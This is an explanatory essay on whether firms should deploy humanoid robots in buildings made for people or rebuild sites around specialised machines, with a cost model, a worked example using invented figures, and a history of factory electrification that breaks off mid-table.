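# Humanoid or specialised robots: will machines fit the buildings we have, or will buildings be remade for machines?

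## Two ways to fit robots and buildings together

Most buildings, tools and streets are sized for people. A firm that wants robots to do physical work in such places can buy robots of roughly human shape and leave the place as it is, or rebuild the place around machines of other shapes. It can also combine the two at one site. The choice affects both the firm's costs and the people who work in these places, visit them or have to deal with the machines when something goes wrong.

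Moving a box from a shelf to a lorry shows the difference. In an ordinary warehouse, a capable enough humanoid robot would do the job much as a worker does. It would walk down the aisle, find the shelf by its printed label, lift the box with two hands, set it on a trolley, push the trolley through a door to the loading bay and stack the box in the lorry. The firm would have to change almost nothing, and a person could work the next shift.

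In a warehouse designed for machines, the same box sits in a bin of standard size, in racking too dense for anyone to walk through. A shuttle on rails pulls out the bin and a conveyor carries it to an arm on a fixed base, which lifts the box with suction cups and puts it on a pallet. A driverless vehicle takes the pallet along a set path to the bay, where a powered conveyor slides the load into the lorry. None of these machines could do another's job, but they don't need to, because the bin is always the same size and the pallet always stops at the same spot. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, an essay in favour of industrial robots, describes the same need for consistency in factories, where installers typically have to make every part arrive in the same place and at the same angle because the arm repeats one programmed motion.

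### Humanoids, specialised robots and the forms between them

The built environment means buildings, streets, ports and fixed equipment, with the dimensions and controls their designers gave them. The controls matter as much as the walls. A lift, for example, has a button at a certain height as well as a shaft and a car.

A humanoid robot is roughly human-sized, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is designed to use places and tools made for people. The draft robotics vocabulary from ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines a humanoid by appearance and movement, as having a body, head and limbs and "looking and moving like a human". *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by purpose, as a robot whose design exploits human-scale features such as doors, stairs, furniture and tools. This definition doesn't require a realistic face.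 Purpose is the more useful test for a question about buildings, because a human-like face doesn't help a robot open doors.

In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) decline to define "humanoid". They argue that requiring any single trait, such as legs or a head, would exclude too many machines, while "any human-like characteristic" would cover nearly everything. The current models they count include both legged and wheeled machines, and average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight.

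A specialised robot, such as a welding arm or a vehicle that carries shelves, has a body designed for a narrow range of tasks. However, ISO's definition of an industrial robot includes the word "multipurpose", and the same arm can indeed weld or spray paint depending on the tool at its end. Much of the arm's specialisation comes after manufacture, when an engineer bolts it down, fits one tool and writes one program.

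Between the full humanoid and the fixed arm lie several forms. Liu and colleagues sort human-like robots into four classes:

| Form | Moves on | Can climb stairs | Dexterous hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body only | Fixed base | No | Optional |
| Two arms and a torso on a mobile base | Wheels | No | Optional |
| Walking robot with simpler hands | Legs | Yes | No |
| Full humanoid | Legs | Yes | Yes |

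They call the wheeled class "mobile manipulator", which is also ISO's term for any arm on a mobile platform, so this row includes both humanoid and specialised robots. The meaning of "humanoid" is changing too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that makers have begun to give humanoids wheels instead of feet and still call them humanoids.

Wheels are worse than legs on stairs, but they can be more stable. Prather and Keller explain this with the support polygon, roughly the patch of floor that a robot's contact points enclose. A robot stays upright without actively balancing as long as its centre of mass is above that patch. A broad wheeled base keeps the centre of mass there even with the power off. A walking robot has to keep moving the patch under itself with each step, and if its power or software fails, a machine weighing 60 kg or more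 falls on whatever is beside it.

### How places assume a human body

A human-shaped site is one whose layout, dimensions and controls are designed for human workers. Policy Gradients describes a factory of this kind, with conveyor belts at hand height, walkways and stairs that suit human movement, and warning lights and alarms for human eyes and ears.

Accessibility rules express the assumption in measurements, because they have to state what body a building must serve. In the United States, they require stair risers of 4 to 7 inches (100 to 180 mm) and treads at least 11 inches (280 mm) deep, with every step in a flight the same. Doorways need at least 32 inches (815 mm) of clear width. Door handles must be between 34 and 48 inches (865 and 1,220 mm) above the floor and work with one hand, without a tight grip or a twist of the wrist. Controls that someone reaches forward to use, with nothing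 in the way, should be between 15 and 48 inches (380 and 1,220 mm) above the floor.

Lifts are designed for passengers who can press a button, walk to the door, and see or hear a signal. A call button must be at least three-quarters of an inch (19 mm) across. After the lift signals that it is coming, its doors must not begin to close for at least T = D / 1.5 seconds, where D is the distance in feet from the waiting point at the farthest call button to the lift door. The assumed walking speed is 1.5 feet (455 mm) a second. A distance of 12 feet therefore gives eight seconds, and T can never be less than five. The signal is a light and a sound, with the sound given once for up and twice for down.

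The same applies to lighting. US workplace rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require enough light on each exit route for "an employee with normal vision" to see along it. A person sent to repair a robot would need that light to get out, even if the robot steers by laser and could leave in the dark.

These figures give a humanoid's designer a ready-made specification, but they help designers of other robots too. Because the same rules serve wheelchair users, they also require ramps no steeper than 1 in 12 in new buildings and door thresholds no higher than half an inch (13 mm). A wheeled robot of modest width, with one arm that reaches 48 inches and pushes with five pounds of force (22 newtons), could in theory open the doors of a fully compliant building, call its lifts and reach most of its floor area. The case for legs is therefore weaker in modern public buildings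 than people usually suggest when they point to stairs, though it is stronger in old houses, plant rooms and ships.

Matching a building's dimensions is only part of fitting in. Humanoids are meant to take over existing jobs without changing how the work is done. Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, points out that this requires hands about as good as human hands, and he doubts that current training methods will produce them. He also advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, but an accessible corridor may be as narrow as 36 inches (915 mm). Under that advice, a humanoid that fits through every doorway could still need a fence or separate operating hours, so the owner would still have to change the building or how it is used.

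A humanoid robot gains nothing from its shape in places that weren't designed around the human body. A pipeline has no floor, motorway lanes are built for the width and speed of vehicles and closed to people on foot, and cranes in a container yard lift steel boxes by fittings at their corners. Engineers lay out these machine-shaped sites around specialised machines, and people may enter rarely or only when the machines have stopped. The human body is also the wrong tool for certain factory jobs. Policy Gradients mentions lifting 2,000 kg and moving semiconductor wafers without contaminating them.

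### Four possible outcomes

A firm can bring robots into work that people do by using robots that fit the workplace as it is. Liu and colleagues expect humanoids to work in human-built spaces "without extensive retrofitting", and Policy Gradients agrees that they can substitute for workers one for one, though it regards them as transition labour. Because the workplace doesn't change, the robot has to handle every latch, kerb and badly stacked shelf that a worker does.

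The owner can instead alter the site to suit the robot. A retrofit changes an existing site so that new machines can work in it, without replacing the site. It can be as small as a ramp over two steps or a line of floor markers for a driverless vehicle. A larger, familiar example is the fenced cell around a welding arm, a small area laid out for a machine within a factory built for people.

Robots and buildings can also be fitted together through an interface standard, which is an agreed size, fitting or signal that lets equipment from different makers work together. If a lift accepts calls by radio, for example, a robot can use it without pressing buttons, and the building keeps its shaft, its doors and the buttons people use. Sometimes the objects that robots handle change too. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, until suction became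 the quickest way to pick up a parcel. No single buyer can create a shared interface. Lift makers, robot makers and building owners all have to adopt the same signal, and each would rather that the others paid for the change.

Finally, a firm can close its ordinary warehouse, or find another use for it, and build a new one with shuttles and dense racking. If the firm automates enough of the work, the result is a lights-out site, a factory or warehouse that runs for long periods with no people on the floor.

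A single warehouse can show several of these outcomes at once, with shuttles in the racking and a humanoid at the loading bay, where the condition of arriving lorries varies. The disagreement is over which should be the norm. Brooks quotes the head of the humanoid maker Figure, who sees a choice between millions of robot types for separate tasks and one humanoid for all of them. That argument treats the site and its tasks as fixed, whereas Policy Gradients does not. If the layout can change, a few simple machines may do work that would otherwise need a very capable general-purpose robot. Humanoids do have one advantage that does not depend on the building. Both Policy Gradients and Liu and colleagues observe that recordings of people at work make better training data for robots with similar bodies.

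### Existing sites and new sites

The owner of an existing warehouse has already paid for its floors, shelves and lifts. Much of that money is a sunk cost, meaning the owner cannot recover it by abandoning the site. Strictly, sunk costs should not influence the decision, but the building still works, and using it for another year requires no new construction. So the owner compares the price of robots and perhaps a modest retrofit with the whole price of a replacement, including the output lost during the move. That comparison favours humanoids and small alterations, at least until the gains from a new layout are large enough to pay for the building as well. Existing sites also limit what a retrofit can do, because the columns are fixed, the floor can bear only a certain load, and people may have to keep working there throughout.

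On an empty plot, the developer would have to buy wide aisles, stairs between levels and lighting throughout, and can leave many of them out in areas where only specialised machines will work. A humanoid's main selling point, that it suits existing buildings, is worth much less here, so it has to compete on flexibility. Flexibility is valuable at this stage because a developer who shapes a building around one generation of shuttles is betting that those shuttles, or others of the same size, will still be the right machines decades later. Some developers may pay for wider aisles as insurance. Even a new site has to receive the lorries that other firms already own, and its repair staff still need a lit way out.

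Either choice can lead to lock-in, where an arrangement persists because switching is costly, even if another would now be better. A warehouse built for machines could easily become locked in if its bins, racks and software fit only one another. Humanoids could also cause lock-in, though less obviously, by making an old layout just productive enough that nobody redesigns it.

These decisions affect three things beyond the firm's own accounts. One is who can enter the building. People can usually still walk down a corridor that a humanoid uses, and a ramp for a wheeled robot may let in someone who couldn't use the old steps, but dense racking leaves no room for people.

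Another is oversight, meaning people's practical ability to see what a system does, stop it, correct it and take over its work. In the ordinary warehouse, a supervisor can watch the robot from the aisle and push the trolley herself if it fails. The shuttle system may have nowhere for her to stand and no trolley to push, in which case she could do neither.

The last is how fast automation spreads. Humanoids that can do the work could enter existing buildings about as quickly as factories can make the robots. A site designed for machines needs land, permits and builders first, but it may then automate far more of the work from the day it opens.

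## When it pays to change the building instead of the robot

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued for humanoid robots at the Computex trade show in May 2025. In the transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, he calls them "the only form of robot that can be deployed almost anywhere brownfield", meaning on sites that already have buildings and equipment. He said people engineered the world for themselves, so a robot with their shape can enter it and do their tasks. He also thinks the humanoid is probably the only kind of robot that will succeed, because makers need large sales to pay for improvements and most other robots sell in small numbers. Other advocates add that human-shaped robots are easier to train. A buyer could accept any one of these claims without the others.

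Nvidia sells to makers of both humanoid and specialised robots. Its *Transcript* of Huang's March 2026 keynote lists the arm makers ABB, KUKA and Universal Robots as partners alongside humanoid companies. But Nvidia has a reason to prefer machines that learn. Huang said at Computex that humanoids would use an "enormous" amount of computing, whereas a conveyor uses hardly any.

### Places and tools that fit people

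In *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026), RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological disruption, starts from the same observation as Huang and adds that a specialised robot usually needs slow and expensive changes to its surroundings. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in 2023 when he wrote that true economic growth from AI comes "when you don't need to design for robots" (quoted in Key's 2026 article for UnHerd).

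*Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) compares humanoids with a dishwasher. The $1,000 appliance washes dishes faster and far more cheaply than a humanoid would, because its designers didn't copy the way a person stands at a sink. Every extra joint, sensor and motor adds to a robot's cost, and a humanoid has all of them whatever the job. Romain Moulin is chief executive of Exotec, which sells specialised warehouse robots, so he has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

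He also asks what would happen if Tesla's humanoid became as fast and agile as a worker, and cheaper. The warehouse would still move goods the way people do, along aisles wide enough to walk in. To move them any faster, its owner would have to change the process, which sellers of specialised machines propose to do from the start.

The dishwasher also supports the case for humanoids, because someone still has to clear the table, load the racks and put the plates away, and people hope a humanoid will do these jobs. The kitchen had to change too, since a dishwasher needs a gap under the counter, a water supply and a drain. That small retrofit is worthwhile because a household washes dishes every day. Moulin accepts that humanoids may make sense in homes and on cramped or unpredictable ground, if they become much cheaper and more capable. RethinkX accepts that a robot in a flat, single-storey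 warehouse may already be cheaper on wheels. Much of their disagreement is about how many workplaces resemble a warehouse, although each expects the kind of robot they favour to dominate the next decade.

Humanoids need some changes to a building. *Humanoid robots*, by McKinsey, which advises industrial firms, reports that Digit, a humanoid tested in Amazon's warehouses, had to work in partly separated areas for safety. Most humanoids also run for only two to four hours on a charge, while a shift lasts eight to twelve, so the site needs chargers or a place to swap batteries. McKinsey still counts the human-sized footprint as a benefit on old sites, especially hazardous ones where an inspection robot has to use stairs and catwalks.

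The argument is also weaker for new sites, and Huang said in the same keynote that firms were planning $5 trillion of new plants over the following three years. Cone and McLoughlin (2025) wrote *Are humanoid robots creepy?* for Oxford Economics, an advisory firm that does not sell robots. They expect robots that don't require buildings to be redesigned to be "incredibly valuable", but say that factories purpose-built for automation could limit demand for humanoids.

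### Training data from human movement

Both Policy Gradients and Liu and colleagues observed that recordings of people at work suit robots with humanlike bodies. RethinkX lists three sources of this data: video, sensor suits and teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. It argues that this advantage matters most now, while the AI that drives robots is immature.

Teleoperation is slow, however. In a film shown during Huang's Computex keynote, Nvidia concedes that human demonstrations "aren't scalable", because there are only so many hours in a day. Its remedy is to use them to generate more training data. Developers record a person steering a robot through one task in one place and use the recordings to adjust a model that generates video. Given a picture and a new instruction, the model produces clips of the robot doing something nobody demonstrated. Another model selects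 the best clips, and software turns them into three-dimensional movements the robot can train on.

If this works well, a human-shaped body matters less as a source of data, since developers can also steer a robot arm on a bench and multiply those recordings. Human recordings are probably most valuable for hands and arms, which makers can mount on a wheeled base. Specialised machines also avoid much of the problem, because a shuttle that slides along a rail has very little to learn. McKinsey notes that humanoids may need billions of simulated interactions to master a narrow task, and may then generalise poorly.

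### One body in large numbers

Huang's claim about volume is the easiest to check. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use. Humanoids are catching up from a low base. 刘 (2026), in *具身智能规模化前夜，NVIDIA在修一条所有人都要走的路*, cites an industry report that Chinese makers shipped over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, more than twice the world total for 2025. Most were bought for research, display or data collection. The founder of Unitree, which sells humanoids, said they had not spread in factories because they were less efficient than people and generalised poorly.

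Industrial arms are already cheap. *International Federation of Robotics Shares Top Five Global Robotics Trends for 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. *Global robot demand in factories 'doubles over 10 years'* (Francis, 2025) gives the federation's count for 2024 as 542,000 robots. If the two figures cover the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000 before installation. For humanoids, Moulin gave prices of $50,000 to $250,000 in 2025, and McKinsey puts the cost of prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000. McKinsey mentions a Unitree humanoid priced under $10,000, but it can carry almost nothing.

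Part of Huang's argument still holds, because the 600,000 robots include many designs of different sizes, and a single humanoid model might eventually outsell any of them. But the designs share parts. Policy Gradients points out that a humanoid's arms use the same precision gears as an industrial arm, so sales of either can make both cheaper. Other robots are also gaining volume. Nvidia's own vice-president for robotics, Deepu Talla, told 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"[인터뷰]* that factories and warehouses had adopted about ten times as many self-driving mobile robots as a year earlier, while general-purpose humanoids needed further research.

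RethinkX also argues that a general-purpose body should be worth more to a robot's owner than versatility is to a human worker, because a robot could move from a factory to a kitchen after a software update, while a person needs months or years to learn a new occupation. Josef Chen, whose company Kaikaku AI makes restaurant robots, told Key that humanoids are like the pick-up truck on a building site, which is useful to have around although a digger does the digging and a crane does the lifting. These views can both be right, because a general-purpose robot would be worth a good deal to a firm whose work changes every week but not to one that repeats the same task all year.

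Key also gives the obvious reply to Clark, that the savings from specialised machines will pay for the redesign if the machines are efficient enough. The efficiency required can be calculated.

### The replacement rule

An owner should keep an old site as long as running it costs less per year than running a new one and paying for its construction. In symbols, the owner keeps the old site while

C_old < C_new + A, where A = K·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

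- C_old is the yearly cost of running the old site, including any robots the owner would have to buy for it.
- C_new is the yearly cost of running the new site.
- K is the one-off cost of the rebuild: construction, machines, installation and any output lost during the work.
- r is the yearly interest rate, written as a decimal, so 8% is 0.08.
- L is the number of years over which the new site has to repay its cost.
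- A is the annual capital cost, which spreads K over those years.

Like a mortgage payment, A is the equal yearly sum that would repay a loan of K, with interest, in L years. The rule includes interest even if the owner pays in cash, because the same money could earn a return elsewhere.

The rule excludes what the owner paid for the old site, because that cost is sunk. If the owner can move out and sell the site, its current sale price is subtracted from K. Both options being compared must produce the same output. The rule can justify a long wait even when everyone agrees that the new layout is better, which may be one reason factories kept their steam-era layouts after electric motors arrived. The rule leaves out how one firm's choice can depend on what its suppliers and customers have installed.

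### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A firm can rebuild its site around specialised machines for $20 million. The new site would last 20 years and cost $3 million a year to run, and the interest rate is 8%. The formula gives an annual capital cost of about $2.04 million, so the rebuilt site would cost about $5.04 million a year, including running costs.

The old site has 100 workstations and $2 million a year of other costs. The firm could put a humanoid at each station. A humanoid costs $30,000 and lasts three years, or about $11,600 a year by the same formula. Upkeep adds $10,000 a year, for a total of about $21,600. If they work at human speed, 100 humanoids cost about $2.2 million a year, which brings the old site's total to about $4.2 million, so the firm should keep the building.

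If the humanoids work at half human speed, the firm needs 200 of them for the same output, assuming it can find the space. The old site then costs about $6.3 million, so the firm should rebuild. The two options cost the same when a humanoid works at about 71% of human speed.

If each station employed a person at $45,000 a year, the old site would cost $6.5 million and the firm should rebuild. Humanoids working at full speed would make the old building worth keeping. In this case, they could postpone the more thorough automation that rebuilding would bring, although people usually discuss them as a way to speed up automation.

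The humanoid's price matters as much as its speed. At full human speed, the old site is cheaper only if each humanoid costs less than about $52,500. That is close to the top of the $20,000 to $50,000 range that McKinsey says humanoids must reach to compete with human labour. If each one cost $150,000, the bottom of McKinsey's range for prototypes, the old site would cost about $8.8 million a year.

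"Speed" here means output per day, which depends on working hours as well as pace. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks involving physical contact, estimates that one arm running for 24 hours produces about 75% of what a person produces in eight. The arm works at only a quarter of human pace but runs for three times as long. A humanoid could also run for 24 hours if its batteries and joints allowed it, and the owner could then buy fewer humanoids.

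Once the firm has bought its humanoids, only their upkeep counts until they wear out. With 200 slow humanoids already bought, the old site costs $4 million a year to run, less than the rebuilt one. So even if buying them was a mistake, the firm should often keep them for up to three years, unless it can sell them for a good price.

### What changes the answer

The break-even speed, above which humanoids in the old building are cheaper, is an easy way to compare other cases. These cases are also invented, and each changes one thing about the example.

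| Change to the example | Rebuilt site, cost per year | Break-even speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.04m | 71% of human speed |
| Only enough work for 50 workstations | $5.04m | 36% |
| Enough work for 150 workstations | $5.04m | 107% |
| Five product changes a year, at $100,000 each | $5.54m | 61% |
| The rebuild stops production, at a cost of $3m | $5.34m | 65% |
| The new layout is obsolete after 10 years | $5.98m | 54% |
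| The rebuild must pay back in five years | $8.01m | 36% |

The volume of work has one of the largest effects on whether rebuilding pays. The rebuilt site costs about the same whether it is busy or half idle, while the owner of the old site can buy fewer humanoids if there is less work. If there is enough work for 150 stations and the rebuilt site can handle it, humanoids would have to work faster than people to be the cheaper choice. This is the dishwasher argument with numbers, and it explains why Moulin's examples come from large warehouses.

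Product variety, by contrast, favours humanoids. A specialised line may need new grippers, fixtures and programs for each product, so the table includes a cost of $100,000 per change. It includes no such cost for humanoids, based on RethinkX's generous assumption about software updates.

The cost of a rebuild includes lost production. A firm could avoid the lost production by building on another plot while the old site keeps running, but then it has to buy land. It could also convert one area at a time, but this limits how far the layout can change.

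L, the life of the site, should be the shortest of several periods: how long the building will stand, how long the lease runs, how long customers will want the product, and how long the machines will remain worth using. A warehouse that could stand for 50 years may have an L of 10 if its owner expects much better machines by then. Robot arms typically wear out sooner. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), an MIT study based on interviews with robot makers, users and research institutes, gives a typical operating target of about 16,000 hours for an arm, with some lasting 80,000. At two shifts a day, or roughly 4,000 hours a year, a typical arm would last about four years and the longest-lasting about 20, so the $3 million running cost in the example has to cover replacement arms.

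A short payback requirement favours the old building more than any other factor. If the $20 million must be recovered within five years, the rebuilt site costs about $8.0 million a year, and the old site is cheaper even with humanoids working at half speed. Moulin says that most makers of purpose-built robots promise payback in "five years or so", which suggests that customers care about this period. If a firm is unsure whether its product or its machines will last more than five years, it can be sensible to keep an awkward building.

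### What it costs to install a conventional robot

A robot arm often costs less than the equipment, software and engineering needed to put it to work. Robotics & Automation News' *IFR report* puts 2018 sales of industrial robots at $16.5 billion, or about $50 billion with software, peripheral equipment and systems engineering. With roughly 422,000 robots installed that year, the average is about $39,000 for the robot and $118,000 for the working system. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) reports that integrating a robot into a production line sometimes costs four to five times as much as the hardware. At the low end, *Models Matter* estimates about $60,000 for a minimal system without a custom cell, built around an arm, gripper and controller that cost $30,000 in 2022.

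Most of this money goes toward making the surroundings predictable. An integrator, usually an outside engineering firm, chooses or builds a gripper, makes fixtures that hold each part in position, encloses the robot in a cage or surrounds it with sensors, connects it to the other machines, then programs and tests it. *The State of Industrial Robotics* found 17 to 20 robot programming languages in use, most of them proprietary. One manufacturer told the researchers that changing a process later meant bringing the integrators back. A robot maker said that smaller firms could often afford robots only for simple tasks. Careful plans can also fail on site. In one project described in *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, the engineers finished their design and then discovered that a pole now stood in the robot's path.

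Humanoids are supposed to avoid these costs, and the worked example assumes that they do. Suppose instead that each one needs $30,000 of setup work to connect it to the firm's software, provide charging, mark off a safe area and teach it the job. If that work must be redone each time a robot is replaced, the old site costs about $5.3 million a year even if the robots work at full human speed, and the firm should rebuild. A buyer therefore needs a quotation for a humanoid doing the actual job in the actual building, because the robot's price alone is a poor guide to which option is cheaper.

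### How AI may lower installation costs

A robot with a camera and suitable software can find a part and adjust its movement to match, so the firm may not need a fixture to hold the part in place. Universal Robots now offers this on its newest arms, using Inbolt's vision software. Wessling (2026), in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller*, lists screwdriving, loading racks and unloading pallets among its uses. Voss (2026), in *Cobot Deployment Cut From Weeks to Hours With Gen 7*, reports the sellers' claim that it cuts setup from weeks to hours by removing fixtures and separate vision hardware. However, setting up one arm is only part of the cost of a whole production line.

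Other suppliers are working on the same problem. ABB has a new driverless forklift that navigates mainly by camera, and Voss cites the company's figure that it is roughly 20% faster to put into service than systems that map their surroundings in two dimensions. FANUC, a large maker of industrial robots, has joined with the software company Palladyne AI to reduce programming and setup. Nordqvist (2026), in *FANUC and Palladyne target the cost of adapting factory robots*, notes that their announcement gives no measured savings. The robotics federation says easier programming and integration are already reducing deployment costs.

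Progress may be slower than the announcements suggest. One manufacturer in the MIT study doubted that easier programming alone would shorten integration, because a production line also has to be reliable, and start-ups' products often didn't fit large factories' older computer systems. Those interviews predate the current generation of AI, but *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of general-purpose robot models, still lists system cost and integration among the obstacles. Policy Gradients says vision-guided arms remain limited to repetitive, predictable actions. If that changes, specialised robots could take on work that now varies too much for them, such as grinding rough castings, welding inside ships' hulls and dismantling car batteries of different designs.

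AI and simulation may also shorten the shutdown during a rebuild. According to the film in Huang's Computex keynote, the electronics manufacturers Quanta, Wistron and Pegatron plan new production lines in a detailed virtual copy of the factory before building them, and save millions by reducing downtime. Engineers can find some collisions and bottlenecks this way while the old line is still running, but a virtual copy would not show the pole unless someone kept it up to date.

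Lower installation costs could have a large effect on the choice. If $15 million of the example's $20 million rebuild is installation and setup, and AI halves that amount, the rebuilt site would cost about $4.27 million a year. The humanoid's break-even speed would then rise from 71% to 95% of human speed. The same advances in AI should also make humanoids better workers. But a humanoid that improved from 60% to 90% of human speed over the same period would still cost more than the cheaper rebuild, although it would cost less than a rebuild at today's installation costs.

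## How electric motors changed factory buildings

American manufacturers faced a similar choice between about 1880 and 1930, as electric motors replaced steam engines. An owner could attach a motor to the old power system and leave the factory as it was, or rearrange the factory to take advantage of electric motors. Many owners at first just attached the motor, and rearrangement became common only in the 1920s. Writers on robots often cite this history as a warning against putting new machines into old layouts.

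Much of the cited evidence goes back to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history of factory power based largely on the journals and meeting reports of engineers who took part in the switch to electric motors.

### The line-shaft factory

In a typical factory of the 1870s, one steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about 3 inches (76 mm) thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts and pulleys connected the line shaft to shorter parallel rods called countershafts, and another belt ran from a countershaft down to each machine. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft.

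Belts also carried power between floors, through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through the same holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in expensive "belt towers". Some line shafts continued outdoors to drive machines in the next building.

An operator started a machine by pulling a lever that moved its belt from a loose pulley to one that turned the machine. The shafts overhead turned from morning to night, however few machines were working. By various estimates, turning the shafts alone took from about a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of drip oilers to lubricate it. Workers had to refill the oilers and shorten the leather belts as they stretched.

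In this kind of factory, the power system largely determined where each machine stood. Machines that performed consecutive steps on the same part might be in different rows or on different floors, so someone had to carry the part between them. The earlier change from water to steam had not altered this. As Devine points out, steam gave owners more choice about where to build and let them run their factories all year, but they still distributed power by shafts and belts.

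### A motor on the old shafts

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. In the earliest arrangement, which engineers called electric line shaft drive, the owner replaced the engine with one or more motors and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and the weaving floors did not change. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another 500, using power from a dam upriver.

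Owners had good reasons to do this. Small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer version of the same history, puts their consumption at 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, against as little as 1.5 pounds for the largest engines. A small printing shop could therefore save money by buying electricity, and its machines ran at a steadier speed in a cleaner room. A large mill had less to gain unless, like Ponemah, it could bring in cheap water power from a distance. Owners already knew how to maintain line shafts and had to replace only the machine that turned them.

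By the end of the First World War, few factories still worked this way, but some older ones carried on for decades. A shoe factory in Maine ran its line shafts from electric motors until 1962.

### Group drive

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding complained that manufacturers saw electricity only as a way to bring power to a factory, when it could also distribute power inside one. He proposed what became known as group drive, in which one motor turns a short line shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, were probably the first large example. Their workshops covered nearly twelve acres and had 43 motors and 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet (37 metres) per motor. Shafts later became even shorter, at only 30 to 50 feet in many machine shops.

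Wires turn corners much more easily than shafts, so group drive affected the shape of buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving those wings from a shaft there would have been very awkward. Owners could also put related machines together in one department, run that department at night without turning every other shaft, and keep the rest of the plant working when the department's shaft broke. Many plants still had a steam engine, but it now drove a generator and could stand in the basement or a separate building. Fire spread less easily without belt holes in the floors and walls, and many owners paid lower insurance premiums.

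Within each group, though, the machines still stood in rows beside a shaft, with belts overhead and oil dripping from the bearings.

Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to between 0.1% and 0.75% of total cost. Some buyers clearly had other reasons for choosing it. A new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's 1893 proposal for group drive although it was the most expensive bid. The 17 proposed motors hung from the ceiling and took up no floor space. They would also reduce the dirt in the air, and they didn't give off sparks, which could have set fire to the lint.

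### Unit drive

Unit drive gives each machine its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed far more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as group drive. If ten machines each need up to 5 horsepower but rarely need that much at the same time, one motor of 7 to 10 horsepower might be enough for all of them. Ten separate motors would need 50 horsepower in total, because each must meet its machine's peak demand.

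Unit drive saved the owner money because there were no shafts to buy, oil or turn, and the roof, which no longer held them up, could be lighter. But equipping a plant for unit drive usually cost somewhat more than equipping it for group drive.

The machines were also a problem because their makers had designed them for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product lines for unit drive. The engineer F. B. Duncan argued that this wasn't enough and that machine tools needed to be completely redesigned around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described building motors into machine tools as only a trend.

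Once the shafts were gone, a machine could stand anywhere and face any direction. The space under the ceiling was free for lights and for travelling cranes, which could lift heavy workpieces in and out of machines all over the plant. Some new buildings had skylights. Workers could take portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of moving it to a machine. An owner could extend the building without rehanging shafts, and a failed motor stopped only one machine.

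Some of these gains were possible by retrofitting an existing building. After the US Government Printing Office changed to unit drive, it fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area, because it could now use space that the shafting had made awkward.

### Why layout mattered more than energy

At a 1901 engineering meeting, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised what manufacturers had told their technical societies. Many said that driving machines with electric motors had raised output by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

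Higher output mattered much more than saving coal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a product costs $100 to make: $60 for materials and $40 for wages, machinery and the building. Cutting the coal bill by a quarter saves at most 75 cents. If the same workers, machines and building produce 25% more, the $40 falls to $32, a saving of $8. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the old shafts.

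Crocker's percentages are weaker evidence than their frequent repetition suggests. They came from firms that had chosen to electrify and were pleased enough to tell other engineers. Some of those firms may have bought better machines or hired better managers at the same time. The percentages also cover electric drive in general, while Devine uses them to explain the appeal of unit drive, which few factories had much of in 1901.

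The extra output had several sources, including steadier machine speeds and better light, but the flow of materials was probably the most important. Unit drive let owners arrange machines in the order a product needed them, so parts moved steadily forward. Moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, according to Harry Jerome's 1934 survey of American industry.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects the productivity gains from electric motors to the shape of the factory. In a single-storey factory laid out in a line, materials can travel from one end to the other without moving between floors or back to an earlier stage. A line-shaft factory could hardly be spread out like this, because longer shafts lose more power to friction. Single-storey buildings were also cheaper to construct once the walls no longer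 had to support heavy shafting. Cheaper buildings and faster production both raised output per dollar of capital.

The change was less abrupt than popular accounts suggest. Keating's six wings were possible with group drive. Ford's Highland Park plant, where the moving assembly line matured just before the First World War, used both group drive and unit drive.

### Why the change took so long

US census figures, which Devine collected, show how factories drove their machinery. The steam column covers only engines that turned machines directly.

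| Year | Steam engines (million horsepower) | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 4.6 | 0.02 | under 1% |
| 1899 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1909 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
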